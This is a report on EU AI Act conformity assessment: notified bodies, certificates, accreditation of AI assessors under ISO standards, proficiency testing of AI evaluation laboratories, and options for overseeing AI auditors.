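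The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that there are no harmonised AI standards for machinery yet. Until these standards exist, manufacturers can rely on those for the AI Act, although most of them are also missing.

### What the sector procedures examine

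Jacobs and colleagues worked out how all these product laws would apply to AI. Their table lists 31 procedures down the side and product categories across the top. A cross marks each procedure that a manufacturer may use, and small numbers show which procedures go together and which are alternatives. Most of the procedures come from a common set of EU modules lettered A to H. For example, module A relies on the manufacturer's own checks, while in module B a notified body examines a design.

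The AI Act's Annex VII closely resembles module H1, which combines quality assurance with an examination of the design. Few of the product laws offer H1, and many offer modules B, C, F or G, which don't require anyone to audit the manufacturer's quality management and keep checking it. Those modules can be enough for a helmet, which stays the same once made, but not for an AI system that keeps learning from its users.

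The mapping also revealed a gap for custom-made medical devices, which are made on prescription for one patient. They need no outside assessment unless they are implants in class III, the highest risk class. Software that guides treatment can be in class III if a mistake could kill, but it isn't an implant. If it were made to order for one patient, medical-device law wouldn't require a notified body to assess it, and so it wouldn't have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems either.

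Jacobs and colleagues think that legislators probably didn't intend this and call for an urgent correction, but the 2026 amendment didn't make one. The gap is probably narrow today, because most medical AI is sold to many hospitals and so isn't custom-made in the legal sense. It would matter much more if doctors began ordering models trained for individual patients.

Manufacturers of toys and some boats can avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, so on a literal reading these products don't "require" an outside assessor and their AI is never high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argued against that reading because it would make another part of Article 43 pointless. The amended article supports their view, since it confirms that manufacturers of high-risk products can still rely on standards, but only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI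 requirements.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus tried to fix the missing audits by adding an assessment of the provider's quality management system to the sector procedures. But it deleted the sentence that applied Annex VII's rules on examining and testing the AI. Jacobs and colleagues warned that if a manufacturer used module H, which relies on quality assurance alone, an assessor could then approve the organisation without examining the AI system.

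Their article appeared on 17 July 2026, nine days after the date of the final Regulation, and the final text is different. The adopted version of Article 43(3) requires the assessor to examine both the AI system and the quality management system. It also applies the rules on periodic audits. For medical devices and the other products still covered by Article 43(3), the adopted text is stronger than both the original Act and the proposal.

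Machines may be an exception. The Commission has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, but its instructions are to amend the list of requirements, not the assessment procedures. A robot manufacturer could still choose a procedure that examines mainly the design or one that examines mainly the organisation, so both gaps that Jacobs and colleagues described could remain.

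### What the CE marking tells a buyer

The CE marking is the provider's own statement that its system conforms to the AI Act and to any other EU law that requires the marking, even when a notified body has done much of the assessment. It isn't a safety certificate, and systems that carry it can have had very different amounts of outside examination.

| Product with the CE marking | Who examined it | What a buyer can ask for |
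|---|---|---|
| Veldkamp's ranking software | Veldkamp | The declaration of conformity and Veldkamp's test results |
| Stadium face recognition, with standards missing | A notified body | The quality management approval and the technical documentation certificate |
| Infusion pump with an AI safety stop | A medical-device notified body | The medical-device certificate, and evidence that the assessment covered the AI requirements |
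| Robot arm with a self-learning safety stop | A notified body for machinery | The certificate or approval, and the name of the procedure the manufacturer chose |

When a notified body is responsible for the assessment under Article 43, its identification number follows the CE marking. The Commission publishes a list of these bodies, with their numbers and what each may assess. Hiring software can correctly carry the marking without a number, because the law doesn't require one for it.

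The CE marking doesn't protect the provider from liability. Jacobs and colleagues warn that a product can pass its conformity assessment without meeting every mandatory safety requirement, so a company that relies on a weak procedure takes on legal as well as technical risk.

### When a certificate ends

A notified body's certificate under the Act lasts at most four years for biometric systems and five for AI in regulated products. The notified body can renew it for the same period after a reassessment. A provider that releases a new version every six weeks would release about 35 versions in four years.

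If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider must have a way to appeal. Veldkamp has no such certificate. If its software stopped meeting the requirements, Veldkamp would have to correct it. If it didn't, the market surveillance authority would have to act.

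A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. Osborne Clarke's text defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count.

This resembles the FDA's change control plans. A notified body can read a biometric provider's planned changes before issuing a certificate, but nobody outside Veldkamp approves its plan. When Veldkamp replaces the language model in version 4.3, it decides whether the change is substantial and, if so, repeats its own assessment.

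A customer can also become responsible for the conformity assessment. If Veldkamp had assessed the software only for office jobs and the hospital retrained it to rank nurses, the hospital would probably become the provider of the modified system and would then have to do the assessment itself. Veldkamp would have to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

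A provider that has sold at least one unit of a system before the new rules start to apply can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until the system's design changes significantly. Hiring software on sale in 2028 could therefore be lawful without ever having had an Article 43 assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

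A certificate can also be suspended or withdrawn because of problems with the assessor, and the AI Act is stricter about this than the voluntary system in which Norcert works. If a national authority suspends, restricts or withdraws a notified body's designation, the body must tell its customers within 10 days. The authority must also examine the effect on existing certificates and require the body to suspend or withdraw any it should not have issued.

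If a notified body's designation is fully withdrawn, a sound certificate it issued can stay valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for it. The authority can grant extensions of three months at a time, up to a total of 12 months. This arrangement depends on another notified body having the capacity to take on the system.

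### No certificate for general-purpose models

Article 43 applies to high-risk AI systems, not to general-purpose models such as the language model inside Veldkamp's product. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

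The Act has no conformity assessment, certificate or CE marking for AI models, so a supplier cannot truthfully advertise its language model as "certified under the EU AI Act". Developers can use codes of practice to show how they comply, but following one does not create a presumption of conformity.

Veldkamp still needs facts about the model to assess its own software, and a written agreement with the supplier is more useful for this than a certification logo. Veldkamp must have such an agreement, and it must cover the necessary information and technical access. The 2026 amendment made breaches of that duty punishable by fines.

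### Why there are so few notified bodies

An assessor that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in its own country. Once the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, they have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if it is not.

The notification uses codes to show what the body may assess. The European Union added these codes to the Act in the 2026 amendment: 11 for product laws, three for biometric systems and eight for types of technology. The company with the stadium system would look for a body with the codes for remote biometric identification and for AI that processes images and video. Hiring software has no code because notified bodies have no role in assessing it.

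Probably few or no bodies had been designated under the AI Act by late 2026, although its rules on designation have applied since 2 August 2025. Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies, argued in 2026 that designation could begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027.

National governments caused much of the delay. They had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the preparations, found that a week before that deadline, 13 of the 27 member states had not announced theirs and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. The study gives three explanations. In France, public bodies reportedly could not agree on how to divide powers. Luxembourg's parliament was still examining a bill it had received months before. Germany had just held an early election.

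Germany planned to notify AI assessors through the authorities that already do this for products such as radio equipment and medical devices, according to *Notification*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. That should save time. But the country still needed an implementing law. The Bundesrat, the upper house, has now cleared it, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies.

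Assessors have also had reasons to wait. Without the codes they could not describe the scope they wanted, and without harmonised standards they had to prepare for more complicated assessments. They also need AI specialists. Team-NB warned the Commission that detailed requirements for staff qualifications would raise costs, and that a shortage of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the Act and delay new products (Taylor, 2025, in *Euro Roundup*). The association expected incomplete applications from AI developers to worsen the shortage, because each could need several rounds of review.

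After the EU agreed to postpone the rules, Team-NB still predicted bottlenecks and "a failed implementation of the AI Act for medical devices". If designation began in early 2027, governments would have less than two years to designate the notified bodies, and those bodies would have to assess the devices in the same period. Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, and it had asked officials to consider compensating them for rising costs. But they have been through a similar process under the medical-device laws, so they know how long one takes.

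The final amendment lets an assessment body make one application for designation under both the AI Act and the relevant product law, where that product law provides for it. A single AI Act designation covers all the product laws for which the body is already designated. A notified body for medical devices can also assess AI before it has an AI Act designation, if its existing notification shows the necessary independence and competence, but it must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028.

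The article sets a deadline for applying under this transition, which suggests that a body with a pending application can continue its work. The amendment's preamble instead describes a power that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end about six months before the rules for medical devices start to apply. The article is binding, but notified bodies and manufacturers would be wise to ask their authorities before 2028 which reading applies.

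The transition does not help biometric providers, whose rules start eight months earlier, in December 2027. If the standards are still missing by then, the company with the stadium system can't assess itself, and if no notified body has the right codes, nobody else can assess the system either. The company would then have to keep a new system off the market until a standard was available or a notified body had the right codes. A market surveillance authority can grant a temporary exemption, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, and keeping banned fans out of a football match would probably not qualify.

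## What an accreditation body checks in an AI assessor

An assessor that wants to become a notified body must prove its competence, and EA calls accreditation the preferred way to do so. Assessors that issue voluntary certificates go through the same procedure. The accreditation body reads the assessor's documents, examines its past decisions and watches its staff at work, and it keeps checking after granting accreditation.

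### One applicant, from application to withdrawal

Suppose Norcert isn't yet accredited for AI and applies to the RvA. It first has to state the scope it wants. ISO/IEC 42006 describes technical areas by the type of AI, such as image recognition or language processing, by its use, such as healthcare or fraud detection, or by both. Norcert asks to certify AI management systems at companies that use language processing in recruitment. A wider scope would attract more clients, but Norcert would have to show it has competent auditors for every area.

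The accreditation body then reviews the applicant's documents. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, the form that India's accreditation board uses for this step, lists the clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. Beside each clause, the applicant writes where its documents address the requirement. NABCB's assessors mark each answer as compliant or not and add comments, and the form has space for two rounds of responses. Norcert has to identify its actual conflicts of interest, such as a sister company that sells AI advice, and document how it removes or reduces each one, because a general promise to be impartial would fail this review.

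At Norcert's office, the RvA's assessors check whether the staff follow these documents. They might trace a finished audit through its file. They check how Norcert calculated the audit's length and why it thought the auditors understood the client's technology. They also check who granted the certificate, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars the auditors from making that decision. If the auditors found a major non-conformity, the file should show that Norcert verified the correction before certifying the client. If Norcert couldn't verify it within six months of the end of the audit, it had to repeat the second stage.

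The assessors then watch Norcert's auditors assess a client, which accreditation bodies call witnessing. At Veldkamp, they would check whether the auditor noticed that an impact assessment left out job applicants and recorded this as a non-conformity. They are judging Norcert, so they don't correct the audit during the visit. For its AI pilot, UKAS witnessed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India.

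Witnessing comes closest to a test of the auditors themselves. But it covers only a few audits, and people who know the RvA is watching will probably prepare better than usual. It also requires an applicant to find a client willing to let an unaccredited body audit it.

Under ISO/IEC 17011, people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to grant the accreditation. Norcert can contest the result. ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021), for example, covers challenges to non-conformities separately from appeals. If the RvA accredits Norcert, it publishes a schedule of the activities the accreditation covers. A buyer should read that schedule, since Norcert's logo looks the same whatever the schedule lists.

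An accreditation cycle can last up to five years, with no more than two years between on-site assessments. Norcert must also report important changes between assessments. If its only two auditors with AI experience resigned, the RvA could suspend Norcert's accreditation for AI without suspending it for other fields. Norcert couldn't issue accredited AI certificates until it had replaced them. If it didn't replace them, or kept issuing accredited AI certificates anyway, the RvA could withdraw the accreditation for AI.

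### Why European accreditors chose ISO/IEC 17065

The RvA assesses testing laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025, inspection bodies under ISO/IEC 17020, management-system certifiers such as Norcert under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and product certifiers under ISO/IEC 17065.

Notified bodies often do several of these jobs at once, and the EU's product laws don't specify which standard to use. If each country chose its own, two bodies could do the same legal work under different requirements. In a May 2026 project update, EA (2026) warned that this could make accreditations hard to compare and competition between assessors unfair. EA therefore had experts from national accreditation bodies, 38 of them so far, review the laws and choose one "preferred standard" for each procedure.

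EA chose ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII, the AI Act's own procedure with a notified body. The notified body audits the provider's quality management system, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 would cover. It also examines the technical documentation of a particular AI system, which EA regards as product certification. For procedures such as module H, which consist of a full quality assurance audit without a separate design examination, EA prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1 and also requires the auditors to know the product.

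Some accreditation bodies would have preferred ISO/IEC 17020 for many of the older product procedures. They argued that assessors often need professional judgement, which ISO/IEC 17065 doesn't specifically mention. EA replied that ISO/IEC 17065's general competence requirements cover it, and that reviewing a design goes beyond inspection. ISO/IEC 17065 also has the practical advantage that a single accreditation can cover everything a notified body does under Annex VII, because certifiers must meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025 when they test and of ISO/IEC 17020 when they inspect.

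On 21 June 2026, EA (2026) approved a supplement to its rules that makes ISO/IEC 17065 obligatory for Annex VII. Accreditation bodies have until June 2027 to implement it. They must also check, clause by clause, that an assessor can judge the evidence and decide on it, and that it can assess a manufacturer's quality system.

For design examinations under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, accreditation bodies must also check specific clauses on testing and product knowledge. Surprisingly, the supplement doesn't require this for Annex VII, even though the notified body may have to test an AI system itself and, as a last resort, examine the model's parameters. The omission matters less than it might, because a certifier that tests must meet the relevant requirements of ISO/IEC 17025 anyway. But a busy accreditor who follows the supplement could check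 an applicant's quality auditors carefully and pay much less attention to whether anyone there can test a model.

Jacobs and colleagues note that preferred standards aren't legally binding. EA's rules require accreditation bodies to use them unless a government's notifying authority publishes a different choice. Medical devices are another exception, because authorities in that sector don't use accreditation to establish a notified body's competence.

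Norcert's accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 would therefore not be enough for it to assess the stadium's face-recognition system. BSI also needs a separate evaluation to become a notified body under the AI Act. ITWeb reported that this evaluation was still under way when BSI announced its British accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to supplement ISO/IEC 17021-1. Applicants now have to meet both standards, for example under the Indian board's criteria for this field (NABCB, 2026).

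The competence rules, which NABCB's form reproduces, set minimum experience for each auditor:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- four years in full-time IT or data-protection jobs, and a year or more of work connected with AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten audit days, or three management-system audits, within the past five years.

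A team leader must also have taken part in at least three complete management-system audits, supervised by someone who has conducted at least three against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people had done that when the standard came out, so until the end of 2027 information security audits can count instead. Many early AI audits may therefore have leaders whose experience is mostly in another field.

One year of AI-related work is a weak requirement. A data-protection officer who spent a year supervising the purchase of a chatbot might meet it without ever measuring a model's error rate. The standard partly makes up for this by requiring the audit team as a whole to understand machine learning, data quality, bias and software development. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. At Veldkamp, that might mean starting from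 a rejected nurse's complaint and finding out why the monthly bias check missed the problem. This skill probably matters more than another year of experience, and an accreditation body can look for it during a witnessed audit.

The people who review the auditors' report or handle appeals need comparable knowledge. The person who grants the certificate can be more of a generalist, as long as a different employee with the technical knowledge has reviewed the report.

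Audit time needs rules because certification bodies compete on price, and the easiest way to make an audit cheaper is to spend fewer days on it. ISO made the annex on audit time a binding part of the standard, and the annex and its worked examples take up almost half of the 31 pages. The certification body can divide the calculated time among its auditors but can't reduce the total. It must allow time for writing the report and add time where necessary to evaluate the correction of each non-conformity. An accreditation body can check all this from the files, but it's harder to tell whether the auditors used the time well.

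The third addition extends the ban on consulting. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already prohibits a certification body from advising anyone on management systems. Under ISO/IEC 42006, Norcert also can't advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, so it couldn't act as Veldkamp's external data-protection officer. It can't carry out Veldkamp's internal audits either, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments".

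Norcert may still teach public courses, as long as the content is generic. It may also visit Veldkamp before the audit to establish the scope and check whether Veldkamp is ready. Preliminary evaluations, such as the one DNV offers, may not go beyond those two purposes. Norcert's auditor may tell Veldkamp that its impact assessment leaves out job applicants, but may not write the missing paragraph or recommend software to write it.

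Several smaller rules address problems common in AI. Before the audit, Norcert must ask whether Veldkamp will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If Norcert can't audit the system properly without it, the audit can't take place until Veldkamp grants access. Norcert can hire individual outside auditors but can't outsource the audit to another firm. Its insurance, or an equivalent, must be proportionate to its clients' turnover. The certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the client to label products, processes or services. Buyers who assume that a certified company's products are also certified would learn otherwise if they asked to see the certificate.

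### Who has been accredited

The RvA gave BSI its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, which BSI (2024) announced on 9 December 2024. UKAS followed in November 2025 and ANAB in March 2026. According to BSI (2026), no other certification body then held all three. BSI (2025) described itself as the first body "in the world" accredited by UKAS, which refers only to UKAS accreditations for this standard. Schellman (2024) had already announced its accreditation from ANAB in September 2024.

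Demand for accreditation grew quickly in America after ANAB opened its programme in January 2024. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems* later counted 15 certification bodies that had applied for accreditation or already held it.

In September 2025, seven bodies, including BSI, were close to finishing UKAS's pilot, and 12 more were working through their applications. ISOQAR and LRQA have since announced their accreditation, ISOQAR in Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). The pilot has ended, and UKAS's ordinary operations team now handles new applications, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

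In Canada, the Standards Council accredited MHM Advisory while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) explains that the council's pilot had given it enough evidence to set expectations for competence and witnessing. MHM then had to move to the final text. Schellman and BSI also received their first accreditations before the standard was final. A buyer relying on an accreditation from before July 2025 should ask whether the accreditation body has since applied ISO/IEC 42006.

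Accreditation now extends to bodies that certify individual auditors. In August 2026, UKAS accredited PECB under ISO/IEC 17024 to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). A PECB certificate is evidence that a person met PECB's requirements, but the employer still has to find out whether that person can audit AI in a particular field, such as medical imaging.

### A proficiency test for AI laboratories

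An accreditation body can establish that a laboratory has qualified staff and sensible procedures without learning whether the laboratory's results are correct. A proficiency test checks this directly. An organiser gives several laboratories the same thing to measure and compares their results. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to compare their results with those of others where possible and appropriate.

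Suppose several laboratories run the same evaluation on the same AI model. The agreed value is 64% of tasks solved, and the organiser allows a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Each laboratory gets a z-score, which expresses its distance from the agreed value in standard deviations:

*z* = (laboratory's result − agreed value) / allowed standard deviation

| Laboratory | Result | Calculation | *z* | Verdict |
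|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | (62 − 64) / 2.5 | −0.8 | Satisfactory |
| B | 70% | (70 − 64) / 2.5 | 2.4 | Questionable |
| C | 72% | (72 − 64) / 2.5 | 3.2 | Unsatisfactory |

By convention, scores from −2 to 2 are satisfactory, scores below −3 or above 3 are unsatisfactory, and scores in between are questionable. Laboratory B should look for a cause, but it may not have made a mistake. If the results of competent laboratories follow a normal distribution with the allowed spread, about one result in 20 will fall outside the satisfactory range by chance.

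The organiser must make sure the allowed spread is realistic. If each laboratory drew its own 200 tasks from a large bank, chance alone would give its result a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, since √(0.64 × 0.36 / 200) ≈ 0.034. About one competent laboratory in seven would then miss the satisfactory range. With 1,000 tasks each, about one in 1,000 would. Giving every laboratory the same tasks removes this source of variation, although a model can still answer the same question differently on different runs.

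Laboratories can also get different results because they set up the model differently. One laboratory might show it a worked example in the prompt, let it run code, or allow 50 attempts at a task where another allows ten. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) that switching only the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, changed GPT-5's score on a programming benchmark by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

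The computers used for a test can also affect the score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic described running the same model on the same tasks with different amounts of computing resources. The most and least generous settings gave scores six points apart, which is as large as the difference between Laboratory B's result and the agreed value.

Government institutes have run into similar problems when testing together. Nine participants from an international network of AI institutes, including those of Singapore, Japan and Britain, tested two models in ten languages. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts, and both people and a language model judged the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the automated judge's reliability varied, and recommends translations that suit the local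 culture and clearer instructions for human judges. If two laboratories mark the same answers differently, they can give the same model different scores.

Another of the network's exercises tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) focuses on how to run such tests rather than on the scores, because the methods are still immature. Neither exercise was a proficiency test in the sense used here, because the institutes were still working out how to measure and had no agreed value from which to calculate z-scores.

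An organiser could supply a fixed copy of the model and specify the prompt, tools, number of attempts, computing resources and marking rules. This would make the results comparable, but the test would mainly measure whether laboratories can follow instructions. A second round could let laboratories choose their own methods, which would be closer to their ordinary work.

The second round would be harder to score. Suppose the evaluation measures how well a model can attack computer systems. Most laboratories use a basic set of tools, but Laboratory B writes better ones and gets 70%. If the organiser uses the participants' average as the agreed value, B's result looks questionable even though B came closest to measuring what the model can do. For dangerous capabilities, the organiser should therefore have experts examine unusually high scores before treating them as errors. Averages are safer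 for checking routine measurements, such as the error rate of Veldkamp's software on a fixed set of applications.

### Recognition in other countries

Suppose a Canadian hospital receives Veldkamp's certificate and has never heard of Norcert. It can confirm that the RvA has signed an international recognition arrangement for management systems and check that Norcert's accreditation covers AI. If both are true, the hospital doesn't need to audit Norcert itself.

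Global ACI, which runs the worldwide arrangement, brings together accreditation bodies and stakeholders from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*. UKAS says accreditations issued under the two older arrangements will stay recognised during the change to the new one, so an older logo on a certificate is no reason for suspicion.

Recognition for management systems in general doesn't extend to AI until the members add the relevant standards. For anti-bribery certificates, members did this in December 2024 by adding the standard that the certified organisation has to meet and the standard that sets extra requirements for its auditors (IAF, 2025). The equivalent pair for AI would be ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006. A buyer who needs full equivalence should check that both accreditation bodies have signed for AI.

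UKAS sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". BSI still obtained three accreditations for the same kind of audit, and said the one from ANAB would give the American market confidence. Some of this may be marketing, and a large company can have other reasons to hold several accreditations. But it suggests buyers don't always rely on a foreign accreditation body, even when its accreditation is formally equivalent.

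Mutual recognition also gives an assessor no legal powers abroad. An assessor outside the EU can act as a notified body under the AI Act only if its country has an agreement with the EU. Without one, an accredited laboratory in Singapore could not issue an Annex VII certificate.

### When the assessor uses AI

Norcert may want a language model to check Veldkamp's records for missing documents. UKAS and DAkkS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* explains how the existing standards apply to such uses. The bulletin adds no new requirements, but it restates that assessors must tell their accreditation body about significant changes to their methods, including adopting AI.

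The notice should describe the AI system, its purpose and training data, where in the assessment the assessor uses it, and how much the assessor relies on it. UKAS and DAkkS distinguish administrative support, advice that could influence a decision, and attempts to delegate decisions to AI. The same translation tool can fall into different categories depending on what Norcert translates with it. For an email about parking, the main concern is confidentiality. But a mistranslation of Veldkamp's test plan could change the outcome of the audit, so Norcert has to show that the tool works well enough for that task.

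People must carry out the final review and make the decision on conformity. Staff could follow this rule in form only by approving whatever the software recommends, so when AI affects essential steps of an assessment, UKAS and DAkkS also require safeguards against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. Staff need enough knowledge to notice the tool's errors.

A tool's errors are especially hard to notice when it leaves something out. Suppose Veldkamp's records contain 20 faults and the software finds 18. An auditor who reads only the flagged passages will never see the other two, however competent they are. Norcert could have someone read a sample of the unflagged records without seeing the software's results, then use the findings to estimate how many faults the software misses. A laboratory that uses a language model to mark thousands of answers needs a similar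 check against human markers.

An assessor must also protect client data, which may mean processing them on its own computers or preventing the AI's supplier from training on them. If Norcert pasted Veldkamp's source code into a public chatbot, it could breach its duty of confidentiality even if the chatbot gave excellent advice. Norcert may also have to update its public description of the audit so that clients know about the AI before they sign.

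### Whether the standard is any good

The RvA can confirm that Norcert applies ISO/IEC 42001 correctly, but not that companies which meet the standard cause less harm. Accreditation bodies have some say over the standards they accept, and NABCB, for example, has a policy for recognising them. But accepting a standard doesn't show that it improves the products of the companies that follow it.

The Canadian pilot exposed a weakness in relying on ISO/IEC 42001 alone. Sartoretto reports that the standard is intentionally general and that in riskier settings it should be paired with schemes for a particular sector or use. Those schemes would add testable criteria and sampling rules, as food safety schemes already do. Without them, two accredited bodies could interpret the same clause differently, or agree on an interpretation that still allows Veldkamp's 60% threshold for older applicants.

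Laboratories can agree on a bad measure too. If an evaluation's questions had leaked into the model's training data, ten accredited laboratories might all report 64% and receive excellent z-scores, even though the model might solve only 40% of new questions of the same kind. The proficiency test would have shown that the laboratories measured the same thing, but the 64% score would mislead a buyer who wanted to know how the model handles unfamiliar problems.

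Evidence on whether a standard works has to come from what happens after certification. For ISO/IEC 42001, researchers could compare complaints, incidents and test results at certified companies with those at similar uncertified companies. Careful companies are probably more likely to apply, so researchers would have to account for this to avoid crediting the standard for care that was already there. A stronger design would follow the same companies from before they applied until several years after certification.

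## Who should oversee AI assessors

EU law allows each member state only one accreditation body, so the RvA oversees Norcert, which has no competing body to turn to. Countries outside the EU can set up oversight differently, and in 2026 several American states and members of Congress began designing their own systems. These designs can be compared by who admits an assessor, on what test, who can remove it, and whether anyone must use it.

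The fourth question often matters most. If the RvA withdrew Norcert's accreditation, Norcert could still sell unaccredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and would lose only the customers who noticed the change. If a law reserved this work for accredited bodies, Norcert would have to stop doing it.

| Arrangement | Who admits an assessor | On what test | Who can remove it | Must anyone use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
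| Single national accreditation body, as in the EU | That body | An ISO/IEC standard, checked through documents, office visits and witnessed audits | The same body | Rarely, though accreditation is the preferred route to becoming a notified body |
| Competing private accreditors | Whichever accreditor the assessor picks | The same standards, or the accreditor's own rules | The accreditor that admitted it | Only if a customer or a law asks for it |
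| Regulator of auditors | A public or state-backed board | Registration, then inspection of finished audits | The board | Yes, for the companies the law covers |
| Profession | A professional body | Training, experience and a code of ethics | The professional body | Only if a law reserves the work for members |
| Government testing institute | Nobody, because the institute does the testing | The institute's own hiring and methods | Ministers or legislators can reform it | Depends on the law |

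### One accreditor or several

No accreditor catches every incompetent applicant. Suppose each accreditor would turn away a particular weak assessor 80% of the time. With only one accreditor, the assessor has a 20% chance of being accredited. If it can apply to three, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one accredits it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Real accreditors use the same standards and probably overlook similar things, so the true figure would be between 20% and 49%. Accreditors could lower it by telling one another about refusals, as EU notified bodies must.

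In the United States, private accreditation bodies such as ANAB, A2LA and IAS compete to accredit assessors. Bodies that sign the international recognition arrangement go through peer evaluation, which sets a common minimum standard. But a scheme owner can ignore the arrangement and approve auditors itself, as AIUC does for AIUC-1.

A single accreditor has drawbacks too. If it misreads a standard, the mistake affects every assessor in the country, and if it is short of AI specialists, applicants have to wait. Competition should shorten the wait, but there is little evidence from AI that it does. ANAB, which has domestic competitors, accredited Schellman for ISO/IEC 42001 only about three months before the RvA, which has none, accredited BSI. UKAS, which also has none, took almost a year longer than the RvA, so something other than competition probably explains the timing.

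### A regulator for auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a state-backed "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of Enron, an energy company. A firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States. Inspectors read a sample of the firm's finished audits every year if it has more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years for most other firms. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the board.

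Before 2002 the big accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review at about the time Enron collapsed. European accreditation also relies on peer review, and its record of one suspension in five years is a little worrying. Unlike the accounting firms, the European bodies don't compete for clients, but each knows that the others will soon vote on its own evaluation.

Accreditation bodies and the PCAOB both review old audit files, but the PCAOB also has legal powers, and listed companies can't hire an audit firm that isn't registered with it. If AI had a similar regulator, its inspectors could review Norcert's file on Veldkamp a year after the audit, ask why the auditors accepted a 60% threshold for older applicants, and fine Norcert if the answer was seriously inadequate.

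Brundage and colleagues want the credentials to come in tiers. A young firm could then qualify for a few weeks of black-box testing without first proving that it could work inside a developer for years. Buyers would also learn more than they would from a single yes or no, if the certificate showed the tier.

The comparison with accounting has a weakness. False accounts often come to light when a company restates its profits or goes bankrupt, and the regulator can then find out what the auditor missed. If an AI auditor wrongly concludes that the risk of a catastrophe is low, the error may go undetected for years. An AI regulator could check that auditors had worked carefully, but it would have few known failures to learn from.

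A body of this kind could also pay for the audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one institution to provide both accreditation and funding, because safety claims now rest on evaluations by the AI companies themselves or by vendors they pick. But if the clearinghouse had spent several years and a lot of money building up an evaluator, its staff might hesitate to withdraw that evaluator's accreditation. A separate committee with its own budget should therefore make decisions about accreditation.

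### Britain's plan for a profession

Britain started with the people who assess AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out plans for a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance, the British term for much of what AI assessors do. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), a report on the same idea, found the field fragmented and its efforts "largely ad hoc".

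A profession admits individuals, who keep their credentials when they change jobs. Credentialing individuals suits a field where testing methods change every few months, because a trained person can learn a new method faster than a committee can standardise it. But a qualified auditor can still do poor work if the employer allows two days for a job that needs ten, or if the client withholds the data. Accrediting the firm covers those problems better, so the two arrangements work best together.

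A voluntary code also has limited force, because an AI assessor expelled from a voluntary body could keep working, whereas a doctor who loses the right to practise must stop treating patients. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so the plan depends on the current government's support.

Frontier AI evaluators have begun writing rules for themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose standard AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Self-written rules can be in place years before a law, but they can also be lenient. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's rules leave large loopholes on conflicts of interest.

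### Testing by the government itself

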